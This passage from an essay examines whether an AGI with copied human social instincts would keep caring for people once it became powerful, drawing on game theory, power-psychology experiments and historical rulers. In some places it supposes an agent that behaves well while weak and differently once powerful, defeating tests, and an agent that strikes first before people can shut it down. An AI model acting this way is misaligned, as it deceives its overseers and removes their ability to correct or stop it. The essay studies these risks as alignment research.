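Cooperation pays when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by *1 − δ* gives *R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP*, and therefore

*δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)*

Suppose *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1. The threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so a player does at least as well by cooperating if there is at least an even chance of another round. Now suppose the strong player becomes less dependent on the weak one, so its own *P* rises while everything else stays the same.

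| *P* for the strong player | Lowest δ at which cooperation pays | Average number of rounds this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 or more | none | – |

The last column treats δ as the chance of another round. When *P* reaches 3, the strong player does as well after a permanent breakdown as it did while cooperating, so the threat of a breakdown does not deter it from defecting, however likely another round is. Another threat would not help, because permanent defection is the worst the weaker player can do in this game.

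The coalitions Boehm describes have the opposite effect. If the group could ostracise a bully for defecting, and so cut his payoff in each later round from 1 to −5, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and even a fairly impatient bully would do better to cooperate.

An agent's thinking speed could also affect whether it cooperates. An agent might meet people once a day, think 1,000 times faster than they do, and discount the future by 0.1 percent for each day of its own experience. It would then experience 1,000 days between meetings, so its δ would be 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. That is too low to make cooperation worthwhile, even when *P* is 1. But nobody knows whether such an agent would discount by its own experience or by the calendar, and it might not discount at all.

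### A drive is not a calculation

The game shows when cooperation benefits a player, but a person who feels sorry for a friend usually isn't calculating benefits. Ancestors with certain drives left more descendants, who inherited those drives. The benefit that made a drive spread need not appear anywhere in the mind of someone who has it.

One example is Edvard Westermarck's explanation of why siblings rarely have sex with each other, which the philosopher Nathan Cofnas discusses in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020). Westermarck thought that people evolved to feel sexual aversion towards those they grew up with, who were almost always their siblings. The aversion's function is to prevent inbreeding, but it is triggered by a shared childhood. It should therefore arise between adopted siblings, where there is no inbreeding to prevent, and fail to arise between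 biological siblings raised apart. Cofnas doubts that the aversion explains the incest *taboo*, but it illustrates how a drive can fail to serve its function.

The main objection to predicting an AGI's behaviour from the conditions in which kindness evolved is that compassion engineers had built into its reward function wouldn't disappear merely because it had stopped benefiting the AGI. Natural selection removes drives that don't aid reproduction over generations, but an individual agent would keep such drives unless it edited them, or unless its makers or competition among its copies favoured versions without them.

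Modern life provides a partial test, because humans have carried old drives into very new surroundings. *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, by the blogger dynomight, scores how strongly modern people still pursue seven goals that probably helped their ancestors reproduce. Avoiding hunger, cold and other immediate physical threats got 9.5 out of 10, status got 10, parenting 7, and friends and family 6. The average across all seven was 8.2. Dynomight admits to inventing these numbers, but it is hard to deny that people still care about such things.

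People have not kept pursuing the evolutionary function behind their drives. A man who wanted as many genetic descendants as possible should donate sperm as often as he could. One Dutch donor may have about 1,000 children, but almost nobody wants to do this. People also use contraception without feeling that they have defeated the purpose of sex. Yet many still want children enough to go through difficult fertility treatment. dynomight thinks one can read this as a failure of evolution or as a remarkable success. For social-instinct AGI, the question is whether the designers want the drive itself or a result it used to produce. An agent might keep a drive to respond to people's smiles but no longer make anyone better off.

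Status is the most disputed case. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre argued that people still pursue the status they evolved to want. They recognise it whether it comes from money, military success or academic citations, and they make plans lasting decades to get it. After many objections, Tyre called the post badly written and claimed only that evolution can make people want something abstract. He compared status with male sexual preferences. A man who finds a woman attractive usually still does after learning that she is infertile, which suggests that the preference is for visible signs of fertility. But people seek prestige on internet forums where they never see each other's faces, so they can't just want certain looks or tones of voice.

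Critics replied that Tyre might be defining "status" as whatever humans turned out to seek, which would make it true by definition that humans seek status. One commenter pointed out that being groomed is a mark of status in some primates, and said that learning this hadn't made them want to be groomed themselves. Another said that nobody had defined status precisely enough to check whether people seek it.

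Byrnes replied in the same discussion that Approval Reward can extend to online praise, but that the desires it produces only partly overlap with a desire for status and can diverge from it. For example, people might become addicted to flattering digital friends. The drive would still work, but the approval would no longer come from anyone whose opinion counted.

Tyre's narrower claim seems right, and it is moderately good news, because a social drive can keep shaping learned desires in circumstances that our ancestors never met. But people who moved from foraging bands to cities still lived among others who were roughly as capable as they were and could withhold admiration. The survival of the status drive is therefore weak evidence about an agent that has no peers.

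### Corruption as an evolved strategy

A drive can also outlast the conditions it evolved in and still respond to present ones, as hunger responds to an empty stomach. In a post of 14 October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, suggested that humans respond to power in this way. Men who used power to take more wives and favour their own children would have left more descendants. But nobody would put a man in charge for promising to do that, and people are not perfect liars. So evolution could have favoured young men who sincerely believed that the old rulers were corrupt and that they would serve the tribe instead. After taking over, they would enjoy power more than they had expected and feel that they deserved its privileges.

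On this account, corruption by power is a conditional strategy, a behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. The young revolutionary's brain already has the circuitry that will make power pleasant, but he doesn't know about it and has no secret plan to abuse power.

If Yudkowsky is right, an agent with an exact copy of human instincts might be sincerely kind while it was weak. It would have no plan to betray its makers, so they would find none if they inspected its goals. Good behaviour in a sealed test would also be poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards, unless the test convinced it that it already had real power.

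Yudkowsky did not expect power to corrupt an AI designed from scratch, because he thought corruption depended on specific evolved circuits that would not appear in its code by accident. But the designers of a social-instinct AGI would be copying evolved circuits on purpose. If the response to power has its own circuit, they could try to leave it out. Byrnes's model suggests that power could also weaken compassion without a separate circuit for corruption, because the compassion circuit reacts less when an interaction feels low-stakes. Engineers would then have to change the compassion circuit itself.

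The evidence for Yudkowsky's hypothesis is thin. He acknowledged that it might sound like a just-so story and that egalitarian bands would have given men few chances to abuse power. Singh and Glowacki weaken that second objection, since some ancestral societies may have had rulers whose position brought real advantages. Zeng and colleagues conclude that institutional power tends to bring out dominant behaviour, which is consistent with a conditional response to power but doesn't show that evolution selected for it. Yudkowsky also described feeling a rush of pleasure when he realised that he could publish a one-sided account of a reporter who had treated him badly, and that nobody would challenge it. He suppressed the feeling within minutes and concluded that people can resist the temptation. But this is one person's introspection, and he may simply have been enjoying the thought of revenge.

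Cofnas argues that evolutionary explanations of morality generally show only how something could have happened, and the same caution applies here. There are also simpler explanations of why powerful people behave badly. Ruthless people may be more likely to seek power, or power may free people to do what they wanted all along. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Why Does Power Corrupt*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post, suggested that rulers act on bad ideas because yes-men praise them. Experiments that assign power at random can rule out the first explanation, at least for the small amounts of power a laboratory can offer. It is harder to tell whether power has changed what someone wants or only removed a reason to hide it.

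## Does power make people less caring?

Powerful people often treat others badly, and researchers usually offer one of three explanations. Power might corrupt people by changing what they want or how much they feel for others. It might reveal what they were like all along, because they no longer need to hide it. Or positions of power might attract callous people who already treated others badly.

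What we should expect from a social-instinct AGI depends on which explanation is right. If power corrupts people through their social instincts, a faithful copy of those instincts could have the same flaw. If power only reveals people's existing character, an agent that cared about people would go on caring, although its makers might struggle to tell, while it was still weak, whether it truly cared. And if callous people are simply more likely to seek power, human rulers are a poor guide to an AI that never sought its position.

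Observing officials and executives can't show whether power makes people less caring. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* that a corrupt leader may have been corrupt before taking office. Experimenters can assign power at random, but their results still depend on who volunteers. In the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, described by MacLellan (2013) in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned healthy students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. The guards abused the prisoners so much that Zimbardo ended the planned two-week experiment after six days.

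In *Corruptible*, the political scientist Brian Klaas describes a later study of people who volunteer for prison experiments (quoted in Ellis, *Disproportionately Sadistic*). The researchers placed two advertisements, only one of which mentioned a prison. People who answered that one scored higher on aggressiveness and narcissism, and lower on empathy and altruism. Random assignment made Zimbardo's guards similar to his prisoners, but both groups may have been more aggressive than most students.

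### Power as a release from restraint

The best-known theory in this field is the approach/inhibition theory of power, which the psychologist Dacher Keltner and two colleagues proposed in 2003. It assumes that people have one system for pursuing rewards and another for avoiding threats. A powerful person controls things that others want and has less to fear from other people, so the reward system dominates. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) summarises the theory this way: powerful people notice possible rewards, think more automatically, act more readily and tend to see others as means to their own goals, while people without power notice possible punishments, think more carefully and often stop themselves from acting.

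Having fewer inhibitions doesn't always make a person worse. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of the prisoner's dilemma in which participants who felt powerful cooperated more, because they thought about the gains from cooperation and worried less about betrayal. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes research in which feeling powerful made people rate their personalities more consistently, which made them feel more authentic. We would expect results like these if power mainly frees people to do what they already want.

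Power could also corrupt someone. If the compassion circuit reacts less when little is at stake, as Byrnes's model suggests, other people's feelings would bring a powerful person smaller rewards and punishments. The kind desires this person had learned earlier would remain at first, but they might slowly weaken with less reward to sustain them. If so, power would mostly reveal a person's character in the short run and corrupt it in the long run.

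### The classic experiments

David Kipnis ran one of the first experiments on the question in 1972. Twenty-eight business students supervised workers in a simulated task, and half the supervisors could give raises, deduct pay or transfer workers. According to MacLellan, these supervisors relied on persuasion in only 16 percent of their 198 attempts to influence workers. The other supervisors relied on persuasion every time, but they had no alternative, so this comparison shows very little.

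Kipnis also found that supervisors with powers rated their workers lower and were less likely to think the workers had tried hard for reasons of their own. Only 35 percent of these supervisors wanted to meet their worker over a coffee or a coke, compared with 79 percent of the other supervisors. But each group had 14 people, so those percentages represent about 5 and 11 people, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 20.

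MacLellan looked for a published replication of Kipnis's study and asked prominent researchers in the field, but found none. In MacLellan's pilot study, supervisors with powers used them in one of 16 attempts, and their ratings of workers showed no obvious difference. The pilot, an undergraduate project, doesn't support Kipnis's finding, but it was far too small to refute it.

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that power makes people worse at seeing things from another point of view. Participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them, and were then asked to draw an E on their foreheads. Those who wrote about having power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them.

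In another of these experiments, 42 students read about a colleague who had a terrible meal and then emailed the friend who had recommended the restaurant, calling the meal "marvelous". The friend had no way of knowing this was sarcasm, but students who had written about having power were more likely to assume the friend would notice it. The two groups differed by 0.77 standard deviations, a large effect for this kind of research.

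Ebersole (2016) and many collaborators repeated the email experiment with 2,969 people, after asking the original researchers for advice. The difference fell to 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10, so any real effect is probably tiny. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reported mixed results with the forehead test, and its combined estimate was compatible with an effect in either direction. Lammers and colleagues, including Galinsky, suggest that the writing task works only on people who can easily remember having power. That could explain some of the failures, but it also means the task is an unreliable way to make people feel powerful.

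Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi used a similar writing task in a 2014 study. Their participants watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers used magnetic pulses to the brain to measure how strongly the participants' motor systems responded. People who had written about having power showed a weaker response than people who had written about lacking it. This is weak evidence that power damages empathy, though some journalists took it that way, because the study involved only a few dozen people and someone whose hand muscles respond less to a video may still care about a friend who is suffering.

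Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, came closer to measuring compassion itself. They had pairs of undergraduates tell each other about experiences that had made them suffer. Listeners with a higher sense of power felt less distress and less compassion. They seemed to read the speaker's emotions as accurately as other listeners did, but they were less interested in getting to know the speaker. This is roughly what Byrnes's model would predict if the conversation felt less important to the listeners who felt more powerful.

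However, the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Power and Compassion Mutually Exclusive?* explains that van Kleef and colleagues used questionnaires to find out how powerful the students already felt. They did not give anybody power, and students who feel powerful may be more confident or less easily upset than others for reasons that have nothing to do with power.

### Real control over other people's money

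Bendahan and colleagues avoided many of these problems by giving randomly chosen students real control over other students' pay. In their first experiment, 162 of 478 business students became leaders. Each leader chose once between accepting a default division of money, giving up a little so that everyone got about the same, and taking extra money in a way that cost the followers more than the leader gained. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had an additional option to take much more.

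Leaders with one follower and no additional option had an estimated 39 percent chance of taking money, compared with 78 percent for leaders with three followers and the additional option. The followers were sitting in the same room, although nobody knew who led whom.

In the second experiment, the students first said what a responsible leader ought to do. Only 3 percent said the leader should take the money, and the experimenters announced this result to everyone. Then 168 students became leaders for 15 rounds. The experimenters gave 72 of them more power, adding two followers after the fifth round and the additional option after the tenth. In the last ten rounds, 53 percent of the leaders whose power had stayed the same took some money anyway, as did 81 percent of those whose power had grown.

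Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire took less money at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them once their power grew. Two other studies found that character makes more difference, and suggest that power reveals traits people already have. Bendahan and colleagues cite work by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in which people who cared less about being moral were more likely to act selfishly when they had power. MacLellan describes a 2001 experiment by Serena Chen and colleagues, who let students divide work between themselves and someone absent. Students who tended to see relationships as exchanges used their power to give the other person more work, while students who felt responsible for others took on more themselves.

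Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) similarly found that power increased feelings of entitlement mainly in people with high testosterone. An AGI wouldn't have hormones, but if people's response to power depends this much on their biology, engineers might be able to leave out some of that response.

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, and suggest that it makes breaking a norm feel less unpleasant. But leaders could have behaved this way even if power didn't change what they wanted. In the second experiment, a leader with one follower could increase her pay from 100 points to 150 by cutting the follower's pay from 70 to 10. With three followers, the same gain took only 20 points from each, because the experimenters kept the followers' total loss constant. An additional option gave her 250 points and left each follower with 10.

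Imagine a leader who likes money but dislikes having more than her followers. Economists often describe such a person with a formula like this:

*value = own pay − β × average gap between own pay and followers' pay*

Here β is how much the gap bothers her. If we fix β at an invented value of 0.5, her choices have these values:

| Choice | Leader's pay | Each follower's pay | Value to the leader |
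|---|---|---|---|
| Default division | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Even division | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Taking from one follower | 150 | 10 | 80 |
| Taking from three followers | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Additional option, three followers | 250 | 10 | 130 |

With one follower, this leader divides the money evenly. With three, she takes some, and once she has the extra option, she takes as much as she can. Her dislike of inequality does not change. Real leaders may not think like this, and power may have changed some of them, but the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

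Even if power changes nobody's values, a superhuman agent would still be a concern, because it would have far more options than any person. Some might bring it a large gain while slightly harming each of several billion people. An agent with a sincere but moderate dislike of harming people might accept many of these options.

### What the larger studies found

Zhu and colleagues ran a preregistered meta-analysis of experiments that gave people a temporary sense of power. It combined 106 comparisons from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants in total. On average, the people who felt powerful were 0.08 standard deviations less helpful, generous or cooperative. The confidence interval ran from −0.26 to 0.11, so the average effect could easily be zero.

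But the effect varies a lot around this average. The variances that Zhu and colleagues report imply that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.67 across experiments, so power may make people much kinder in some situations and much less kind in others.

Whether others could see participants' behavior seemed to matter most. People who felt powerful behaved better than people who felt powerless when others could see them, by 0.75 standard deviations, and worse when nobody could, by 0.37, though the second result just missed statistical significance. People who felt powerful also responded well to appeals that stressed a benefit to themselves, but appeals to altruism made no clear difference. Zhu and colleagues think that power makes people focus on their own goals, which often include a good reputation.

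I would not lean heavily on the figure of 0.75, however.

It comes from only 10 comparisons in four papers. Two of those papers, an unpublished one by Yang Chi and a published one by Yang and colleagues, describe experiments with the same numbers of participants and the same proportions of women, so the meta-analysis has probably counted the same two experiments twice. The other six comparisons are all positive, with a simple average of about 0.6.

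The table of individual studies also has errors. In about 20 rows, the confidence interval doesn't contain the effect listed beside it. Most of these intervals seem to be missing their minus signs, and the average for unseen behaviour agrees with the listed effects. So the main result may well be right, but it still needs an independent check.

Some newer experiments suggest that powerful people's kindness is not always for show. In *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), people in high-power roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to damage their own reputation to help others or prevent harm. In a separate study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more money anonymously. *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025) describes an experiment with 199 people in which power made participants more grateful,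 and therefore more willing to return favours. This effect may not carry over to an agent for whom people could do very few favours.

Research on social class is relevant too, because wealth, like power, makes people less dependent on others. *Social class and prosociality* (Wu et al., 2025) combined 471 studies. People of higher class were slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis*). If independence by itself made people selfish, we would expect the opposite.

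Part of the disagreement may come from using "power" to mean two things. The University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018) describes research that separated power over other people from control over one's own life. Power over others was associated with aggression and exploitation, while personal control could have the opposite effect, and a superhuman agent would have a great deal of both kinds of power.

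Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker and Diederik Stapel had published a similar distinction in 2009. Stapel later admitted inventing data, and journals have retracted more than 50 of his papers. Investigators did not find that his co-authors had taken part in the fraud, but it is safest to give no weight to the power experiments he co-authored. He was not involved in the experiments described above.

Briefly holding modest power doesn't seem to make people less caring in general. It seems to make their behaviour depend more on their goals and circumstances. This fits better with the idea that power reveals character than with the idea that it corrupts. Sturm and Antonakis (*Interpersonal Power*, 2013) had already noted that the consequences of power are not always negative and that power gives people more freedom to express themselves.

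### Rulers with almost unlimited power

A student who controls three other students' pay can't do much harm, so history may be a better guide to great power. In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), the anthropologist Laura Betzig compared 104 societies. In the most hierarchical ones, men at the top could usually settle disputes in their own favour and even kill without punishment, and they had far more wives or concubines than other men. The pattern appeared in many unrelated cultures, so a few unusually bad men can't explain it. But many despots had fought for their positions, so they may have been less caring than most people before they gained power. Large harems also reflect a sexual drive that an AGI's designers would have no reason to copy.

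Hereditary monarchy weakens this kind of selection, since an eldest son usually inherits whether or not he craves power. *History's Masters*, by the economists Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer, uses this to study European monarchs from the tenth century to the eighteenth. Inbreeding made some heirs less able than others, and it had little to do with the condition of their countries. States did worse under the less able monarchs. This is good evidence that a monarch's personal qualities mattered, but the study measured ability, not compassion. Heirs also grew up at court expecting to rule, which may have affected their characters long before they had any power.

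Leopold II allows a more direct comparison, because he had very different amounts of power in two places. As king of Belgium from 1865, he had to work with an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession. During those years Belgium restricted child labour and gave many more men the vote. In the Congo, Leopold's agents forced villagers to collect rubber, took hostages, and mutilated or killed people who resisted. Many historians think millions died.

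The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has argued that political institutions explain this contrast better than Leopold's racism does. A difference between two people can't explain it, since Leopold ruled both countries. Still, racism probably made the cruelty easier, as did Leopold's distance from the Congo, which he never visited. His case also doesn't show that power changed him, because he may have cared just as little about Belgian workers but had to take account of their representatives.

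Some rulers have restrained themselves. Jigme Singye Wangchuck, who became king of Bhutan in 1972 at 16, gave up much of his power in stages, pressed for an elected government that many of his subjects didn't want, and abdicated in 2006. But during his reign the authorities also drove out tens of thousands of Nepali speakers, and the refugee camps in Nepal eventually held more than 100,000 people. A ruler who is willing to give up power can evidently still preside over great harm to a minority.

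Byrnes's example of a restrained ruler is Lee Kuan Yew, the prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Singapore became far richer under Lee, and he was strict about corruption among officials. His government also detained opponents without trial, one of them for more than 20 years. Lee's career is some evidence that a person can hold great power for decades and keep working for the public. But he had to win elections, attract foreign companies and get along with much larger neighbours. We also can't estimate how often power leaves people's good intentions intact by picking out rulers who turned out well.

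### Which causes would a superhuman agent share?

Some cruelty by rulers comes from fear. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs who reigned between 600 and 1800, and found that about 15 percent were murdered, or roughly 1 percent for each year on the throne. A king facing that risk had a reason to kill his rivals even if he felt sorry for them.

A superhuman agent that nobody could overthrow would have no such reason. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI*, an essay about who should control a superintelligent AI, makes a related argument about humans, predicting that most people now in positions of power would produce very good outcomes if their power were unlimited and secure. This view is attractive partly because such a ruler would give up almost nothing by being kind. But Leopold had little to fear from the people of the Congo, and he exploited them because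 he wanted money. Security helps only if the ruler cares about people at least a little and doesn't want something else that requires harming them.

An agent would also have to become secure first. For a while it might be able to do serious damage while people or other AIs could still shut it down. It could then have the same reasons as a medieval king to strike first.

The causes of bad behaviour in human rulers therefore apply to a superhuman agent to different degrees:

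| Possible cause | Would a superhuman agent share it? |
|---|---|
| Fewer bad consequences for selfish acts | Yes, probably to a much greater degree |
| Weaker reactions to other people's feelings | Possibly, if its designers copied the human compassion circuit without changing it |
| Callous individuals seeking power | Not in the same way, but developers or competition could favour ruthless AIs |
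| Flattery and isolation from criticism | Possibly, if praise were rewarding and people were afraid to criticise it |
| Fear of overthrow | Yes until its position was secure, and much less afterwards |

It is hard to predict how flattery would affect a superhuman agent. If it could read people well, it would notice insincere praise more often than a king does. But Approval Reward depends on how others seem to feel, and people who were afraid of the agent would have good reason to seem delighted. To resist flattery, the agent would need to want honest opinions more than it enjoyed pleasant ones.

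Laboratory power is smaller in scale than all of this. The leaders in the second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues earned about $59 on average, and they were still subject to the university and the law. But they were more secure than most kings in one respect, because their followers could not retaliate. This makes it more worrying that about half of the leaders with only one follower broke a rule they had just endorsed.

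The experiments were also too short to show whether power weakens compassion gradually. Rulers hold power for long enough, but they also grow old, lose friends and survive plots, so it is hard to tell whether power or something else changed them. An agent that thought 1,000 times faster than people would go through a reign as long as Lee's in about 11 days.

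## Would it still care about beings far weaker and slower than itself?

An agent's compassion, however strong, only helps beings that trigger it. The set of beings whose welfare an agent cares about is its moral circle. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes lists a wrong moral circle among three failures he has thought about at length, and he distinguishes two kinds of error. A false negative is indifference to someone who matters. An AGI might feel nothing for people, just as most people feel nothing for bacteria. A false positive is concern for something that has no welfare, such as a teddy bear. Acting on that concern could use up resources that people needed.

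False positives already happen. Byrnes's example in *Social drives 1* is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and tried to help it.

### What would the agent recognise as a person?

The crude inborn detectors behind Byrnes's person flag worked well for our ancestors because almost nothing except a person looked, sounded and moved like one. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests that the detectors reliably lead people to care about family members but not about bacteria, with flies and bees somewhere in between. People's feelings about the cases in between can change during their lives. Someone who thinks of bees as automatons may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do.

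A superhuman agent might know most people only as bank records, typed messages, medical scans and dots on a map. An inborn face detector wouldn't respond to any of these. Humans manage fairly well without seeing faces. A letter from a friend can move us, and people blind from birth feel compassion. On Byrnes's account, learned predictors take over from the crude inborn detectors. An AGI could presumably learn the same connections, but only if it spent enough time with actual people to learn that the records were about them.

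False positives could be more common for such an agent than for us. Animated assistants and other AIs can have human faces and warm voices, so an agent with unmodified human detectors might feel more for a cartoon shop assistant than for a patient it knew only by number.

Byrnes doubts that people simply care about others in proportion to how similar they are. If they did, an AGI with a perfect copy of the human instinct would care mostly about other AGIs. We do care more about apes than fish, and more about fish than microbes, but dogs are friendly to goats, and people seem to like elephants for their faces and the way they move. He thinks engineers could make the detectors respond to whatever they chose, and could even build an AGI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens gross.

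That would fix the inborn part, but the learned part is harder to control. If AGIs first developed social feelings by cooperating with each other in a simulation, Byrnes says it would be impossible to know in advance whether they would later treat humans as friends, outsiders or objects. Cannell expects the feelings to carry over to humans if the simulation contains realistic ones, since people easily see minds in animals and even inanimate objects. But people who see a mind in a pig often still eat it, so recognising a mind is not enough to ensure kind treatment.

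### Why sympathy pays for looking away

*Social drives 1* lists five ways a person can fail to feel sympathy for someone who is suffering. The observer may not be paying attention, may not see the sufferer as a person, may see them as an enemy, may see them as unimportant, or may wrongly believe they are doing well. In the simplified formula given earlier for the compassion circuit, each failure either stops the circuit from running or changes one of the four factors. The table reuses the earlier invented numbers for a close friend in misery.

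| What the onlooker does | What changes in the formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and watches her suffer | Nothing | −0.58 |
| Thinks about something else | The circuit doesn't run | 0 |
| Stops seeing her as a person | Person flag falls to 0 | 0 |
| Comes to see her as an enemy | Friend-or-enemy falls to −0.7 | +0.45 |
| Comes to see her as unimportant | Arousal falls to 0.1 | −0.07 |
| Persuades himself that she is fine | Perceived feeling rises to +0.3 | +0.22 |
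| Helps until she really is fine | Perceived feeling rises to +0.3 | +0.22, minus the effort of helping |

All five failures feel better to him than watching her suffer. Persuading himself that she is fine feels as good as making her fine, and takes less effort. Sympathy therefore gives people a reason to stop noticing suffering as well as a reason to relieve it. Byrnes thinks people do all five in practice.

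He finds it more puzzling that anyone ever keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He attributes this partly to Approval Reward, because people enjoy imagining others admiring their compassion, and partly to anxiety, which draws attention back to a problem involuntarily. He also mentions love and an innate drive to think about and interact with other people. An engineer who copied only Sympathy Reward would leave all of these out. Even one who also copied Approval Reward might omit anxiety to build a calmer machine, without realising that anxiety would have helped keep the machine's attention on people in trouble.

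Experiments suggest that people avoid sympathy when they expect it to be expensive or difficult. The psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) showed participants either one child or eight children in need. Participants who expected a request for money felt less compassion for eight children than for one, but those who expected no request did not. In 11 later studies with 1,204 participants, Cameron and colleagues (2019) repeatedly let people choose between a task that required empathy and one that didn't. People tended to avoid the empathy task, which they described as harder and less pleasant. The avoidance disappeared when the researchers led participants to think they were good at empathising. This is mildly encouraging, because a superhuman agent would probably be very good at understanding people and helping them.

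However, Approval Reward doesn't always stop people from looking away from others' problems. Byrnes discusses a pattern that the blogger Jai jokingly named the Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics. People tend to blame anyone who gets involved in a problem without fully solving it, even if they made it better, and to ignore those who stayed away. An agent that cared about blame could therefore learn to avoid people it could only partly help.

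### The five failures in a very fast agent

Speed most directly affects the first failure, **inattention**. To an agent that thinks 1,000 times faster than people, someone talking at a normal rate would seem to produce one word about every seven minutes. A single footstep would seem to last more than eight minutes, so a detector tuned to the rhythm of human walking might never respond unless engineers slowed its input. Even if its detectors worked, the agent would have a long time between words to think about other things, and it would find other AIs far more engaging.

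Suppose a child runs into the road three seconds before a car arrives. The agent would experience those seconds as 50 minutes, so it could plan a much better rescue than any human bystander could. But if its machinery moved no faster than ordinary machinery, it might finish planning in the first minute. For the other 49 minutes, thinking about the child's danger would be painful, and thinking about something else would bring relief.

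The agent might still care despite this. In Byrnes's account, desires fade when they stop predicting reward, so long gaps between meetings shouldn't matter much by themselves if each meeting is still rewarding. A person can go months without seeing an old friend and still be delighted by a visit.

The agent could also fill the gaps by talking to thousands of people at once. But human sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of beings in need. In an early-1990s survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said they would pay on average about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Later surveys have often found that people are willing to pay more to prevent larger harms, but the amounts usually rise much more slowly than the harms.

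A related finding has replicated less well. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) reported that people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry girl in Mali, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the study with 1,004 participants and found no such difference. Naming and describing one victim may therefore not increase giving much, but there is still good evidence that concern grows too slowly with the number of victims. Engineers could perhaps avoid that slow growth in an AGI by adding up a separate reaction for each person, although nobody knows how this would change the rest of its motivations.

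The second failure is **not seeing a person**. Byrnes suggests this can happen when someone seems like an automaton rather than a being with felt desires. An agent that could predict people's sentences before they spoke might easily get that impression. But parents can often predict exactly what their toddler will do next, and they don't usually love the toddler less for it.

In 2006 the psychologists Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske scanned the brains of a small group of students as they looked at photographs. A region that usually becomes active when people think about other people responded much less to pictures of homeless people and drug addicts. In a follow-up, the region responded more when students had to judge what food the person pictured would like. Both studies were small, and low activity in one region doesn't prove that anyone saw the people in the photographs as less than human.

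Other researchers doubt that people usually deny their victims' humanity. Florence Enock, Harriet Over and colleagues (2021) pointed out that many earlier studies had asked mainly about desirable human qualities. When the researchers added undesirable qualities that are just as distinctively human, participants attributed more of those to the groups they disliked, which looks more like ordinary dislike than dehumanisation.

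A study by Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. Dehumanising someone made participants more willing to hurt that person for their own gain, but not more willing to hurt someone they thought deserved it. People who want revenge need a victim who can understand what is happening. An AGI without spite would be more likely to harm people as a side effect of getting something else than out of revenge, and harm of the first kind is what dehumanisation seemed to make easier.

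The third failure is **enmity**, in which the agent might come to see people as enemies. In Byrnes's model, people come to seem like friends when good things happen around them. For a superhuman agent, the beings most likely to help would be other AIs, which could answer its questions immediately and lend it computing power. People might mostly keep it waiting, refuse it permission and threaten to switch it off. If the designers prevented the friend-or-enemy value from becoming negative, the agent could not enjoy human suffering, but the value might still drift to zero and leave it indifferent to people.

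The fourth failure is that the same difference between humans and AIs could make people seem **unimportant**, because an ordinary person, unlike another AI, could not change the agent's future. This is the low-arousal problem that power creates. The designers might fix it by setting a minimum level of arousal for every human, but the agent might then find eight billion people overwhelming.

The fifth failure is a **mistaken belief that the other person is well**. Byrnes thinks people recognise feelings in others partly by drawing on what they know of their own. He also warns that someone who assumes everybody is like them may want others to be in situations that only they themselves would enjoy. An agent that had never been tired, hungry or short of time would have little experience of its own to help it understand people who had. It could learn about human feelings from books and brain scans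 and predict them accurately, but that knowledge would help only if it reached the circuit that produces the reward.

### How people treat those who depend on them

Humans already have great power over several kinds of weaker beings, and their record is very mixed.

Among beings much weaker than adult humans, babies are treated best. In the United States, only about 7 in every 100,000 infants die by homicide before their first birthday, even though they are defenseless and disrupt their parents' sleep for months. But American parents have doctors, police and safe places to leave a baby they can't keep. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson (1984) found evidence of infanticide in descriptions of 39 out of 60 societies, often in cases where the mother could not have raised the child. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, parents left tens of thousands of babies a year at foundling hospitals,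 where a large share of them died.

A pet's good life depends on one household continuing to like it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 97 percent of American pet owners said their pets were part of the family, and about half said their pets were as much a part of it as any human member. Yet American shelters killed about 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024, mostly because nobody wanted them or they were ill.

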